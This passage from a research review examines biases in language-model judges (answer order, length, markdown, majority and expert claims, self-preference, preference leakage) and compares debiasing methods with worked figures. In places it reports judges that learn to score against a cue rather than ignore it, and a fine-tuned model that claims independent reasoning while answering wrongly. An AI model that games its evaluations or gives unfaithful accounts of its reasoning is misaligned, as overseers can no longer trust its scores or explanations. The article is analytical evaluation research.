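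They also leave open whether a more accurate model is less biased. If "indistinguishable" applies to accuracy as well as robustness, the accuracy reward failed to make the model more accurate. The ablation would then not show that better accuracy leaves sensitivity to majority opinion unchanged. In the JudgeLRM experiment, by contrast, accuracy improved and the flip rate fell.

### What transferred to other cues

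Wang and colleagues trained a model only on majority claims, then tested it on expert endorsements, irrelevant personal details and the order of the options. They report that robustness transferred to expert endorsements and personal details but not to order. The results look less favourable when we compare accuracy when the cue favours the right option with accuracy when it favours the wrong one. The table shows both accuracies for Qwen3-4B on the test questions, with the difference in points.

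| Cue | Before training: favours right / wrong option | Difference | After training: favours right / wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | 83.8% / 70.1% | 13.7 | 91.9% / 83.3% | 8.6 |
| Expert endorsement | 82.5% / 73.1% | 9.4 | 87.9% / 75.6% | 12.3 |
| Irrelevant detail | 78.8% / 45.9% | 32.9 | 77.5% / 85.0% | −7.5 |
| Right option first / second | 93.2% / 47.7% | 45.5 | 90.4% / 40.9% | 49.5 |

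A model that ignored a cue would be about equally accurate whether the cue was right or wrong. For majority claims, training reduced the difference in accuracy by more than a third. For expert endorsements, the model became more accurate whether the expert was right or wrong, but the difference grew. Robustness to false endorsements rose from 68.5 to 72.9 percent, while robustness to true ones fell from 87.9 to 84.2 percent, so the average barely changed.

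A separate test used only true endorsements, which raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model checks expert claims and does not simply reject them. It also suggests that the trained model benefits more from such claims than the untrained one. That is useful if the claims come from real experts, but endorsements would not affect an invariant model at all.

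The large improvement with irrelevant details is doubtful. The untrained model's four scores for this cue are almost identical on the validation and test questions, although the two sets cover different subjects and the model's accuracy on prompts without a cue differs by 11 points between them. One set of figures may have been copied into both tables by mistake. Other models improved much less. Robustness to details that favoured the wrong option rose by 6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 39 for Qwen3-4B.

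The results for order are also hard to interpret. On the test questions, the gap between right options placed first and second grew from 45.5 to 49.5 points. On the validation questions, which cover the same subjects as the training set, it shrank from 51.3 to 24.8. After training, Qwen3-1.7B's gap also grew on the test questions and shrank on the validation questions. Training may have reduced position bias only on the subjects it covered.

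Even this is uncertain because of how the researchers built the position test. According to the paper, they swapped the two options and kept track of the right one. Accuracy on ordinary prompts should then be an average of the two position scores, weighted by how often the right option comes first. The right option would have to come first in 64 percent of the questions to produce the untrained model's 77.0 percent, but in 88 percent to produce the trained model's 84.4 percent. Both models answered the same questions, so the position test probably used different questions or a different prompt. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning also have the same score in both positions, to three decimal places, in all four tests, which is implausible if the researchers tested each position separately.

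The abstract of the version accepted at the ICML conference, *Treat Bias as Noise* (2026), adds verbosity to the biases that decreased without direct training against them and does not mention position bias. The safest conclusion is that training against one cue reduced sensitivity to that cue. Its effect on other cues was uncertain or absent.

### Learning to sound independent

Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, using examples of correct reasoning when a majority claim was present. Qwen3-4B's accuracy without a claim rose to 82.0 percent, but its robustness to false claims reached only 68.8 percent. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 84.3 to 52.1 percent, close to chance.

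The researchers read 50 samples of reasoning from each version. After supervised fine-tuning, 89 percent of the samples contained a statement of independence, such as a promise not to let popular opinion influence the answer, but only 12 percent drew on relevant subject knowledge. After reinforcement learning, 72 percent contained a statement of independence and 87 percent drew on relevant knowledge.

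One question asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, with 900 and 100 as the options. The prompt included a claim that 61 people believed the answer was 900, which is correct, since 900 is 2² × 3² × 5². The supervised model wrote that it would not be influenced by popular opinion, then chose 100 without factoring either number. It had learned the wording of independent reasoning from its training examples, but this did not help it find the answer. This is another reason not to treat a judge's explanation as evidence that it is unbiased.

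### Size, format and the step to real judging

Larger untrained models were only slightly better at resisting a false claim that the majority favored the wrong answer. When shown this claim, Qwen3-4B answered 70.1 percent of questions correctly, Qwen3-8B 72.5 percent and Qwen3-14B 75.2 percent. The same training raised the 4B model to 83.3 percent but the 8B model only to 77.4 percent, so the benefit did not grow with size. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 25.4 to 38.7 percent after training, but with two options per question, it still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

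The number of options also matters. When Wang and colleagues restored the original ten options, the untrained Qwen3-4B kept 84.4 percent of its answers after a false majority claim, compared with 63.6 percent with two options, and training added only 2.8 points. False expert endorsements remained a serious problem, as robustness to them was 37.5 percent before training and only 50.8 percent after it.

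All of these tasks are multiple-choice questions with known answers, and the model answers them itself. Open-ended judging has no known answer, and the training labels may reflect preferences to which the cue is legitimately relevant. Wang and colleagues changed "Robust LLM Judges" in their paper's title to "Robust LLM Reasoning", and they list open-ended judging and models with more than 70 billion parameters among the cases still to be tested. Their results support the claim that an explicit reward for independence can work, but do not show how much it would help the judges in use in December 2026.

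### Newer answers and unseen questions

Even when training reduces a judge's errors, the improvement may not last. A judge learns from answers by the models available during training, but developers then use it to evaluate newer ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this with an older and a newer group of answer-writing models. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style maths problems, the older models solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems per attempt, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50 percent.

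The researchers built pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising the better writer. They then trained three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. They measured consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both orders of the answers.

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. Part of this drop may have nothing to do with training, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to spot. A second comparison controls for this by testing both groups of judges on the stronger models' answers. Judges trained on such answers beat those trained on weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data does reduce accuracy.

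Training judges on newer answers, from stronger models, hurt their scores on older answers, from weaker models, less than the reverse. On the older answers, judges trained on newer ones scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older ones. Continued training, first on older answers and then on newer ones, balanced performance across both groups better than training on either alone.

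The judges also lost accuracy on questions that had not appeared in training. Singh and colleagues separated this from the effect of new answers by comparing unseen questions with training questions that had new answers. Every model did worse on the unseen questions. The judges' higher accuracy on familiar questions may therefore come partly from knowing the solutions rather than from better judgement.

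Lower accuracy on new answers can allow a higher flip rate. But the flip rate may not rise, because a judge can also lose consistent accuracy by making the same mistake in both orders. Developers who want to know whether an old judge has become more biased need to repeat the swap test on new answers.

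## What reduces the bias that accuracy leaves?

Developers can reduce a judge's remaining bias by changing how they query it, training it further, or correcting its scores statistically. Changing the queries takes little effort and works with any model, but each change reduces the bias from only certain cues. Training can cover more cues, but some of the published gains seem to come from judges that learned to score against a cue rather than ignore it.

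### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. An answer that wins both times gets one point, and if the winner changes, each answer gets half a point. A preference for one slot then helps both answers equally. For the judge in the swap-test example, the better answers get 80 points out of 100, the same as its order-averaged accuracy. Averaging removes the effect of the slot preference on the scores, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

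Averaging the verdicts from both answer orders cannot remove a bias toward features of the answers, such as length or heavy formatting, because the judge will favour the same answer in both orders. This kind of bias could explain the example judge's errors on all 10 pairs that it got wrong in both orders.

Many developers record a tie when the two verdicts disagree. If every pair has a winner, this lowers the example judge's accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, because each disagreement now counts as a full error instead of half of one. But if human graders called some of those pairs equal, the ties may be correct.

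Soumik tested this rule on five judges available in spring 2025 and reported the results in the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 24 percent of which humans had labeled as ties, the rule raised every judge's agreement with the human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

### Hiding labels

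Deleting a label from the prompt removes its effect completely, because the judge never receives it. Developers can remove author names, give every file the same name, and leave out other graders' opinions.

Deleting names does not remove self-preference, which can depend on an answer's style. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers about as much without names as with them. Rewriting both answers in one style, as Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues did, can reduce this preference. But rewriting is riskier than deleting names because it may also change an answer's quality.

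Hiding a label lowers accuracy when the label carries information. In the worked example with the stronger-model label, a developer who hides the label loses 5 points of accuracy but is protected if the label stops being reliable. Some labels are also needed for the task. For example, a judge may need the date of an answer to decide whether it is outdated.

### One dimension at a time

Jinming Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by asking judges to compare answers on five dimensions instead of giving one overall impression. Across four models, self-preference on pairs of equal quality fell by an average of 31.5 percent. This reduction is relative, so a judge that started at +0.307, as LongCat-Flash-Chat did in their main test, would still score about +0.21.

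The idea comes from research on human decisions, where splitting a hard judgement into simpler ones makes people rely less on intuition. It does not fully remove self-preference, because a judge that rates its own style as clearer will still favour its own answers on clarity. All five dimensions also share one prompt, so the verdict on one can influence the next. Separate prompts would prevent this but require five requests per comparison.

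Scoring by dimension seems to do little to improve accuracy, based on a similar strategy in Soumik's comparison. The judges in that comparison scored both answers on five criteria and gave a verdict in the same reply. Their agreement with human labels on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes were statistically significant. On LLMBar, Llama 3.3 70B lost 8 points.

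### The order of the score options

Pointwise judging removes bias from the order of the answers, but it can introduce bias from the order of the scores. Many prompts list the possible scores with a description of each, and a judge may favour a score because of its place in that list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models choose from a list of five score descriptions, shown in ten orders so that every score appeared in every position twice. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20 percent of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

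Averaging the ten scores cancels this preference but does not always bring the judge closer to human ratings. Compared with ten runs in a fixed order, it significantly raised the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the strongly biased judges. It did not significantly lower the correlation in any combination. On SummEval, the correlation rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B.

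Some of the gain may come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from cancelling the bias. The judges ran at temperature 0 by default, so ten runs of the same prompt would produce nearly the same score. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

These small shifts can matter when a judge selects the best of several answers. According to Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, changing only the order of the score list changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

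### Formatting bias and nine strategies compared

Soumik found that judges were more biased by markdown formatting than by the order of the answers. He compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. When both slots held identical answers, no judge's preference for a slot exceeded 0.04. When two answers had the same content and only one used markdown, the preference for markdown was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four judges.

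The figure for position bias understates the effect of order on ordinary pairs, because it comes from identical answers, which are easy to judge equal. On MT-Bench, recording a tie when the two orders produced conflicting verdicts raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points. Many verdicts must therefore have changed because of the order or by chance.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the formatting pairs themselves. They chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The gap suggests a real bias, but two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs.

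The strategy with the largest accuracy gains did not reliably reduce this bias. It combined step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, and a comparison of the answers in both orders, with conflicting verdicts recorded as a tie. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. GPT-4o went from neutral between a short answer and a padded version of it (−0.04) to preferring the padded one (+0.28), and three of the other four judges also moved towards longer answers.

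Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better against formatting bias, but most of the bias remained. The preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Few of the accuracy gains are firmly established. Soumik made 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, enough for one to look significant by chance, so he used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After correction, the combined strategy's gains on MT-Bench for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points) remain significant under both statistical tests. Claude's gain of 7.3 points from reasoning alone remains significant under only one.

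The best strategy also depended on the benchmark. On LLMBar, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74 to 87 percent and didn't lower any judge's accuracy.

### Juries

A jury takes the majority of several verdicts. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 78 percent of the time:

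0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three evaluators are each right 70 percent of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 70 percent of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang had each model vote several times on the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, and estimated the correlation between its errors. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Under the statistical model they used, combining three votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 would raise accuracy from 70 percent to only 70.4 percent.

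That model's predictions for LLMBar missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 0.8 points, whereas predictions that assumed independent errors missed by 7.8 points. Juries of different models were also less accurate than independent errors would predict, so mixing model families doesn't make errors independent.

Different models can also share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, and a jury of those judges would probably prefer it too. A mixed jury is better suited to reducing self-preference, because each judge favours different answers and has only one vote.

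Yang, Hou and Yang also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7 percent accuracy on LLMBar, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0 percent. The debate results are uncertain because the software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not log how often this happened.

### A second model that checks for bias

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate bias detector to the judge. The detector receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. If it finds bias, it sends its reasoning to the judge, which decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a fixed limit.

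The researchers trained detectors on 1,670 examples of a larger model's reasoning about biased and unbiased verdicts. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the results of eight judges from 2024 when they used an 8-billion-parameter detector. The cue always worked against the right answer, except in the order test, which only swapped the two answers.

| Cue | Accuracy with the cue | Right both with and without the cue |
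|---|---|---|
| Length | +37.2 | +26.2 |
| Claimed majority | +9.9 | +4.1 |
| Emotional tone | +8.5 | +5.9 |
| Order of the answers | +0.8 | +7.2 |

A simple instruction to avoid these biases achieved much less. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the results by −0.5 to +2.4 points.

The gain on length is probably overstated. The researchers cut the right answer to a maths problem down to its bare result, about two tokens long, and left the wrong answer with its full working, so the right answer was always the shorter one. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer on 92 percent of the problems. On 44 percent, it also chose the right answer when both had full working, but on another 48 percent it was right only when the right answer was short. A judge that ignored length would not show such a gap, so the detector may have steered it towards short answers. Haoyan Yang and colleagues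 saw this shortcut in a detector they had trained without reasoning.

The tests of majority claims and tone have a similar weakness, because a judge could score better on them by opposing the majority or the cheerful answer. In the test of order, the judges became more consistent, but their accuracy barely changed.

The detector's training examples of length bias were all maths problems, yet it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2 to 79.6 percent. This shows that the detector can transfer to a new subject, but not that it can transfer to a new cue. The detector added an average of 6.6 seconds per example.

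### Training on both orders together

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed how reinforcement learning compares a judge's outputs. Ordinary GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for the same prompt. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its outputs are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. Each reward then equals the average for its prompt, so the judge learns nothing from either order.

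J4R links the two orders. It samples 16 outputs for each and gives every output an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / SD of all 32 + (R − mean of its 16) / SD of its 16

Here R is the output's reward and SD is the standard deviation. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the second term is zero because all 16 rewards in each order are equal. But if a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation over all 32 outputs are both 0.5, so right outputs get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training now discourages the judge from picking the first answer when it is the worse one.

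The researchers started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and logic questions. The table shows results on JudgeBench, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Right in both orders | Consistent after a swap | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
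| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7 | 77.7 | 62.9 |
| J4R | 56.9 | 81.1 | 66.3 |

J4R reduced the flip rate from 31 to 19 percent, more than either version of ordinary GRPO did. Austin Xu and colleagues count a judgment as accurate only if it is right in both orders, and by that measure the judge improved by 7.7 points. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance on a benchmark of 350 pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging more consistently rather than from getting better at recognising the better answer. By the same calculation, order-averaged accuracy on a larger benchmark of 1,483 reasoning problems rose from 53.4 to 54.8 percent.

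The training varied only the order of the answers, so there is no reason to expect the judge to be less sensitive to length or tone. The training also lowered the judge's accuracy on some tasks outside reasoning, from 83.3 to 77.8 percent on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0 to 67.7 percent on long answers to open-ended questions. The narrow training data are a more likely cause than the new comparison. When the researchers started from a weaker model with no specialised training as a judge, scores on both tests rose.

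### Training in stages

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches it to follow an explicit rubric. DPO then trains it to prefer judgements that do not depend on order, length or formatting. Finally, GRPO rewards consistency between evaluation formats, so that an answer with the higher score in pointwise mode should also win in pairwise mode.

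The technical appendix describes training that is less specific to bias. In the DPO stage, the preferred judgement comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so the two may differ in general quality as well as bias. The GRPO stage rewards pairwise verdicts that match the reference scores, not the judge's own scores, so it largely applies an accuracy reward to both formats.

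The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on 76.8 percent of the PandaLM test set, up from 69.6 percent before training. Without the DPO debiasing stage, it reached 75.7 percent, and its accuracy on two other test sets was 1.2 and 3.4 points lower, so the stage improved accuracy slightly. These comparisons don't include flip rates, so they don't show how much bias the stage removed or whether the judge resists cues that were absent from training. Consistency between pointwise and pairwise verdicts rose from 60.6 to 65.5 percent, but the verdicts still contradicted each other in about a third of cases.

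### Training against twelve biases

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers a wider range of cues, 12 in all: length, citations, formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone, needless detail, a claimed majority, the order of the answers, the phrase "wait, wait, wait" between them, and statements of the author's gender or race.

On this benchmark, the more accurate of the 11 judges that write out their verdicts tended to have a lower Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of right verdicts that a cue turns wrong. The correlation in the published figures is about −0.83. But among seven reward models with similar accuracy, between 79 and 83 percent, the rate ranged from 11.4 to 26.6 percent. One of these models was twice as sensitive as another, though both were about 83 percent accurate.

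To reduce this sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues added biased examples to the training data. They began with pairs in which one answer was known to be better. For cues within an answer, such as very confident wording, GPT-4o wrote another answer that contained the cue and a subtle error. For answer order and majority claims, they changed the prompt instead. GPT-4o checked that the original answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9 percent of examples that failed this check.

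Qwen2.5-7B went through a short supervised stage, then GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for bad formatting. The reward has no term for invariance to the cue, so only the data discourage the bias, by attaching the cue to worse answers. Epistemic Independence Training, by contrast, attaches its cue, a claim of majority support, to right and wrong options equally often.

The table shows the results in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the approximate share of verdicts that the cue changed in either direction.

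| Training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Bias Sensitivity Rate | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 28 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 22 |
| Ordinary and biased pairs | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 21 |

Training on ordinary pairs alone reduced the Bias Sensitivity Rate by about a quarter, and adding biased pairs roughly halved what remained. However, the resulting judge was 5.3 points more accurate with the cue than without it, while a judge unaffected by the cue would be equally accurate in both cases. It had probably learned to treat the cue as a sign of a worse answer, though some rewritten answers may instead have been easier to reject. Putting the same cues on the better answers would help distinguish these explanations.

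The Bias Sensitivity Rate does not show this problem because it counts changes in only one direction. When changes in both directions are counted, the biased pairs hardly helped, since the cue changed about 21 percent of verdicts with them and 22 percent without them. The changes had shifted from errors to corrections, but the judge's verdicts still depended on the cue. Some of these changes may also be due to chance.

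A reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. When the cues were present, its accuracy fell from 74.3 to 58.4 percent without biased examples but rose from 75.5 to 80.5 percent with them.

Training and testing used the same 12 types of cue, so these results do not show whether the benefit extends to other types. A comparison with OffsetBias, an earlier training set of flawed answers that look good, suggests it may not. OffsetBias does not target the 12 cues individually, and a judge trained with it had a Bias Sensitivity Rate of 20.5 percent, almost the same as with ordinary pairs alone. The training method also differed, so this is only weak evidence.

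### When reducing bias costs accuracy

How debiasing affects accuracy depends on whether the cue had been leading the judge to right or wrong verdicts. Reducing the cue's influence raises accuracy if the cue draws the judge away from better answers that the judge could otherwise recognise. Most tests of debiasing measure this case because they put the cue on the worse answer. The gains in these tests don't apply to ordinary prompts, where the cue may be absent or on the better answer.

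If a judge becomes more consistent but still cannot distinguish the better answer, its accuracy stays about the same. This probably explains most of J4R's result. The comparison still becomes fairer, because neither system benefits from its answer's position in the prompt.

Reducing the bias lowers accuracy as long as the cue is a useful sign of quality. The method itself can also lower accuracy, for example when a developer records ties on pairs that all have a winner.

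Training on too many biased examples has a similar drawback. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of biased pairs in the training data and tested the judges on four general benchmarks. When the data had one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, the judges' agreement with the reference labels was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after training on ordinary pairs alone. With equal numbers, it was 5.2 to 8.4 points lower, and the Bias Sensitivity Rate was no better (11.9 percent, compared with 10.8).

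## Whose labels is the judge accurate against?

A judge's accuracy is its agreement with reference labels. If the people or models that produced those labels favoured long answers, training the judge for accuracy makes it more biased, because favouring long answers increases its agreement with the labels.

### How accuracy can increase bias

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the raters always choose it. In the other 40 the answers are equally good but one is longer, and the raters choose the longer one 65 percent of the time. Nothing else in those 40 pairs predicts their choice. Three judges get all the clear pairs right and differ only on the equal ones:

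| Choice between equal answers | Expected matches on the 40 equal pairs | Accuracy on all 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 20 | 80% |
| Picks the longer answer 65% of the time | 21.8 | 81.8% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 26 | 86% |

The judge that best predicts the raters' labels is more biased than the raters. When two answers were equally good, the raters chose the longer one 65 percent of the time, so a judge matches them most often by choosing the longer one every time. Collecting more votes per pair and using the majority as the label makes the labels more biased. With three independent raters, the majority picks the longer of two equally good answers 72 percent of the time, and with five it does so 76 percent of the time.

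The labels can also point to the worse answer when the difference in quality is small. Suppose raters would choose the better answer 60 percent of the time if both were the same length, and extra length multiplies an answer's odds by 65/35, or 13/7. If the worse answer is longer, the odds of the better one fall to

6/4 × 7/13 = 42/52

Raters now choose the better answer only 45 percent of the time, so the judge that is most accurate against their labels picks the worse one. Following the cue produced more correct verdicts in the earlier example with the stronger-model label, but here it only produces more verdicts that match the raters. An accuracy score does not distinguish between the two cases.

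### What human labels reward

Human raters tend to choose longer answers, by a margin that varies between datasets. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons and the 12 judges did so in 64.9 percent. In comparisons of overall quality, the judges favored longer answers more than people did only when the lengths differed greatly. The judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long, but no more often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter.

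*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57 percent of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, another preference dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators favoured wordier and more heavily formatted answers in each of three human datasets, though the preference for wordiness was about twice as strong in one as in another. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940.

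None of these figures proves that the raters were biased, because a longer answer may be more complete. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. They controlled for which model wrote each answer, since better models may also write longer ones. After they also controlled for formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into a 52 percent chance. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were also associated with winning.

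These small effects add up over many votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking did not clearly match independent tests of capability any better, so the adjustment may have removed signs of quality along with bias.

A more direct test is to change an answer's presentation while keeping its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as list formatting or jargon, and then asked people and models to choose between the two versions. They also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data for training reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time.

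Reward models trained on Skywork strongly preferred lists in the rewriting test, and people preferred them about as often. Further training against this preference therefore raised the models' rate of disagreement with the human raters from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. A developer who considers the preference for lists a bias would call this progress, even though it made the models less accurate against these raters' labels.

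The reward models chose exaggerated jargon far more often than human raters did, even though the Skywork labels favoured the answer with more jargon only 54.4 percent of the time. This fits the example above, where a slight preference in the labels becomes a strong one in the judge. The models could also have acquired some of the preference before they were trained on the Skywork labels.

Raters also differ in their preferences. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people who had requested shorter answers, including in past conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, while people who had requested longer ones gave it more. For someone who wants detail, length is part of quality. A judge trained on pooled labels applies the average preference to everyone.

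Position can affect human labels too. Excluding ties, the *PRIMEAPE* annotators preferred answer A over answer B in 58 to 64 percent of judgements on every criterion except safety. This could be position bias, or stronger answers may have appeared as A more often. Voters on Compar:IA showed no such preference, choosing A 49.9 percent of the time.

When a judge disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong. In 8.9 percent of the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label. In more than half of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator had seen a tie. The judges may share a bias that makes them favor one of two equal answers, or the annotator may have missed a difference, since only one person labelled each comparison before review.

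### Do judges and people perceive length alike?

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected verbosity ratings from 151 people and three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The judges' average rating of each model had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words in its responses, compared with 0.44 for the human raters.

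Much of this gap could be noise. The human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about the square root of 0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for this gives

0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 0.79

which is close to the judges' figure. The human sample was also smaller, covering 300 of the 2,500 responses.

The judges' verbosity ratings were almost a word count, but there is only weak evidence that people rate verbosity very differently. The raters also described the responses without comparing their quality. A judge that measures length precisely could still reward, penalise or ignore it when assessing quality.

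### Labels from other models

Many developers use a language model to label training data because it costs less than human labelling. When a new judge is scored against those labels, its accuracy measures agreement with the older model, including any bias the older model has. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a judge that scored 90.8 on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 87.3 for a much larger judge. The developers say that the comparison used model-generated labels and that they had not validated the judge against the preferences of people who use these languages.

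A judge can also favor a model trained on data that the judge, or a related model, wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this bias preference leakage and the trained model a student. It differs from self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers, because the student is a different model that has learned to write like the judge.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both to write training data and to judge. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The models that had written the training data then judged the fine-tuned models against each other in pairs on two sets of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

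The leakage score compares the win rates that the two judges give the same student:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the excess is 10/50, or 20 percent. If there are no ties, Gemini's student has the same excess, so the leakage score is also 20 percent. A score of zero means that the judges agree on average.

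| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The two pairs that include Gemini show a large effect, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost none. But the score only detects leakage on which the judges disagree. If GPT-4o and Llama are biased toward the same style, they could both overrate the same student and still get a score of zero.

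Closer relationships produced more leakage. In the Mistral test with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8 percent when they were more distant members of the same families. The score also rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the related model.

The leakage score also depends on how the student learns. The scores in the table come from students that imitated a teacher's answers. When students instead learned from human-written answers and a teacher only labelled which of two responses was better, the score was 5.2 percent. Students therefore seem to pick up much more of what the judge prefers when they copy a model's text than when they learn from its labels.

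The judges did not need to recognise their students, and did no better than guessing when asked to. A small classifier could still tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the teachers had left traces in the text. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on programming and writing.

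The leakage score doesn't include an independent measure of quality, so Li and colleagues also used human labels. GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' answers 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Calibrating its verdicts on separate labelled examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. All the judges in the main experiment date from 2024.

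### A length control that rewarded short answers

Benchmark designers can try to remove the effect of length from the labels, but they can overcorrect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes RewardBench as limiting preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues checked the published data and found that the limit was not strict, since the preferred answer was longer in 40.3 percent of pairs. But it was strong enough to reverse the usual pattern of longer answers being preferred, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7 percent of pairs.

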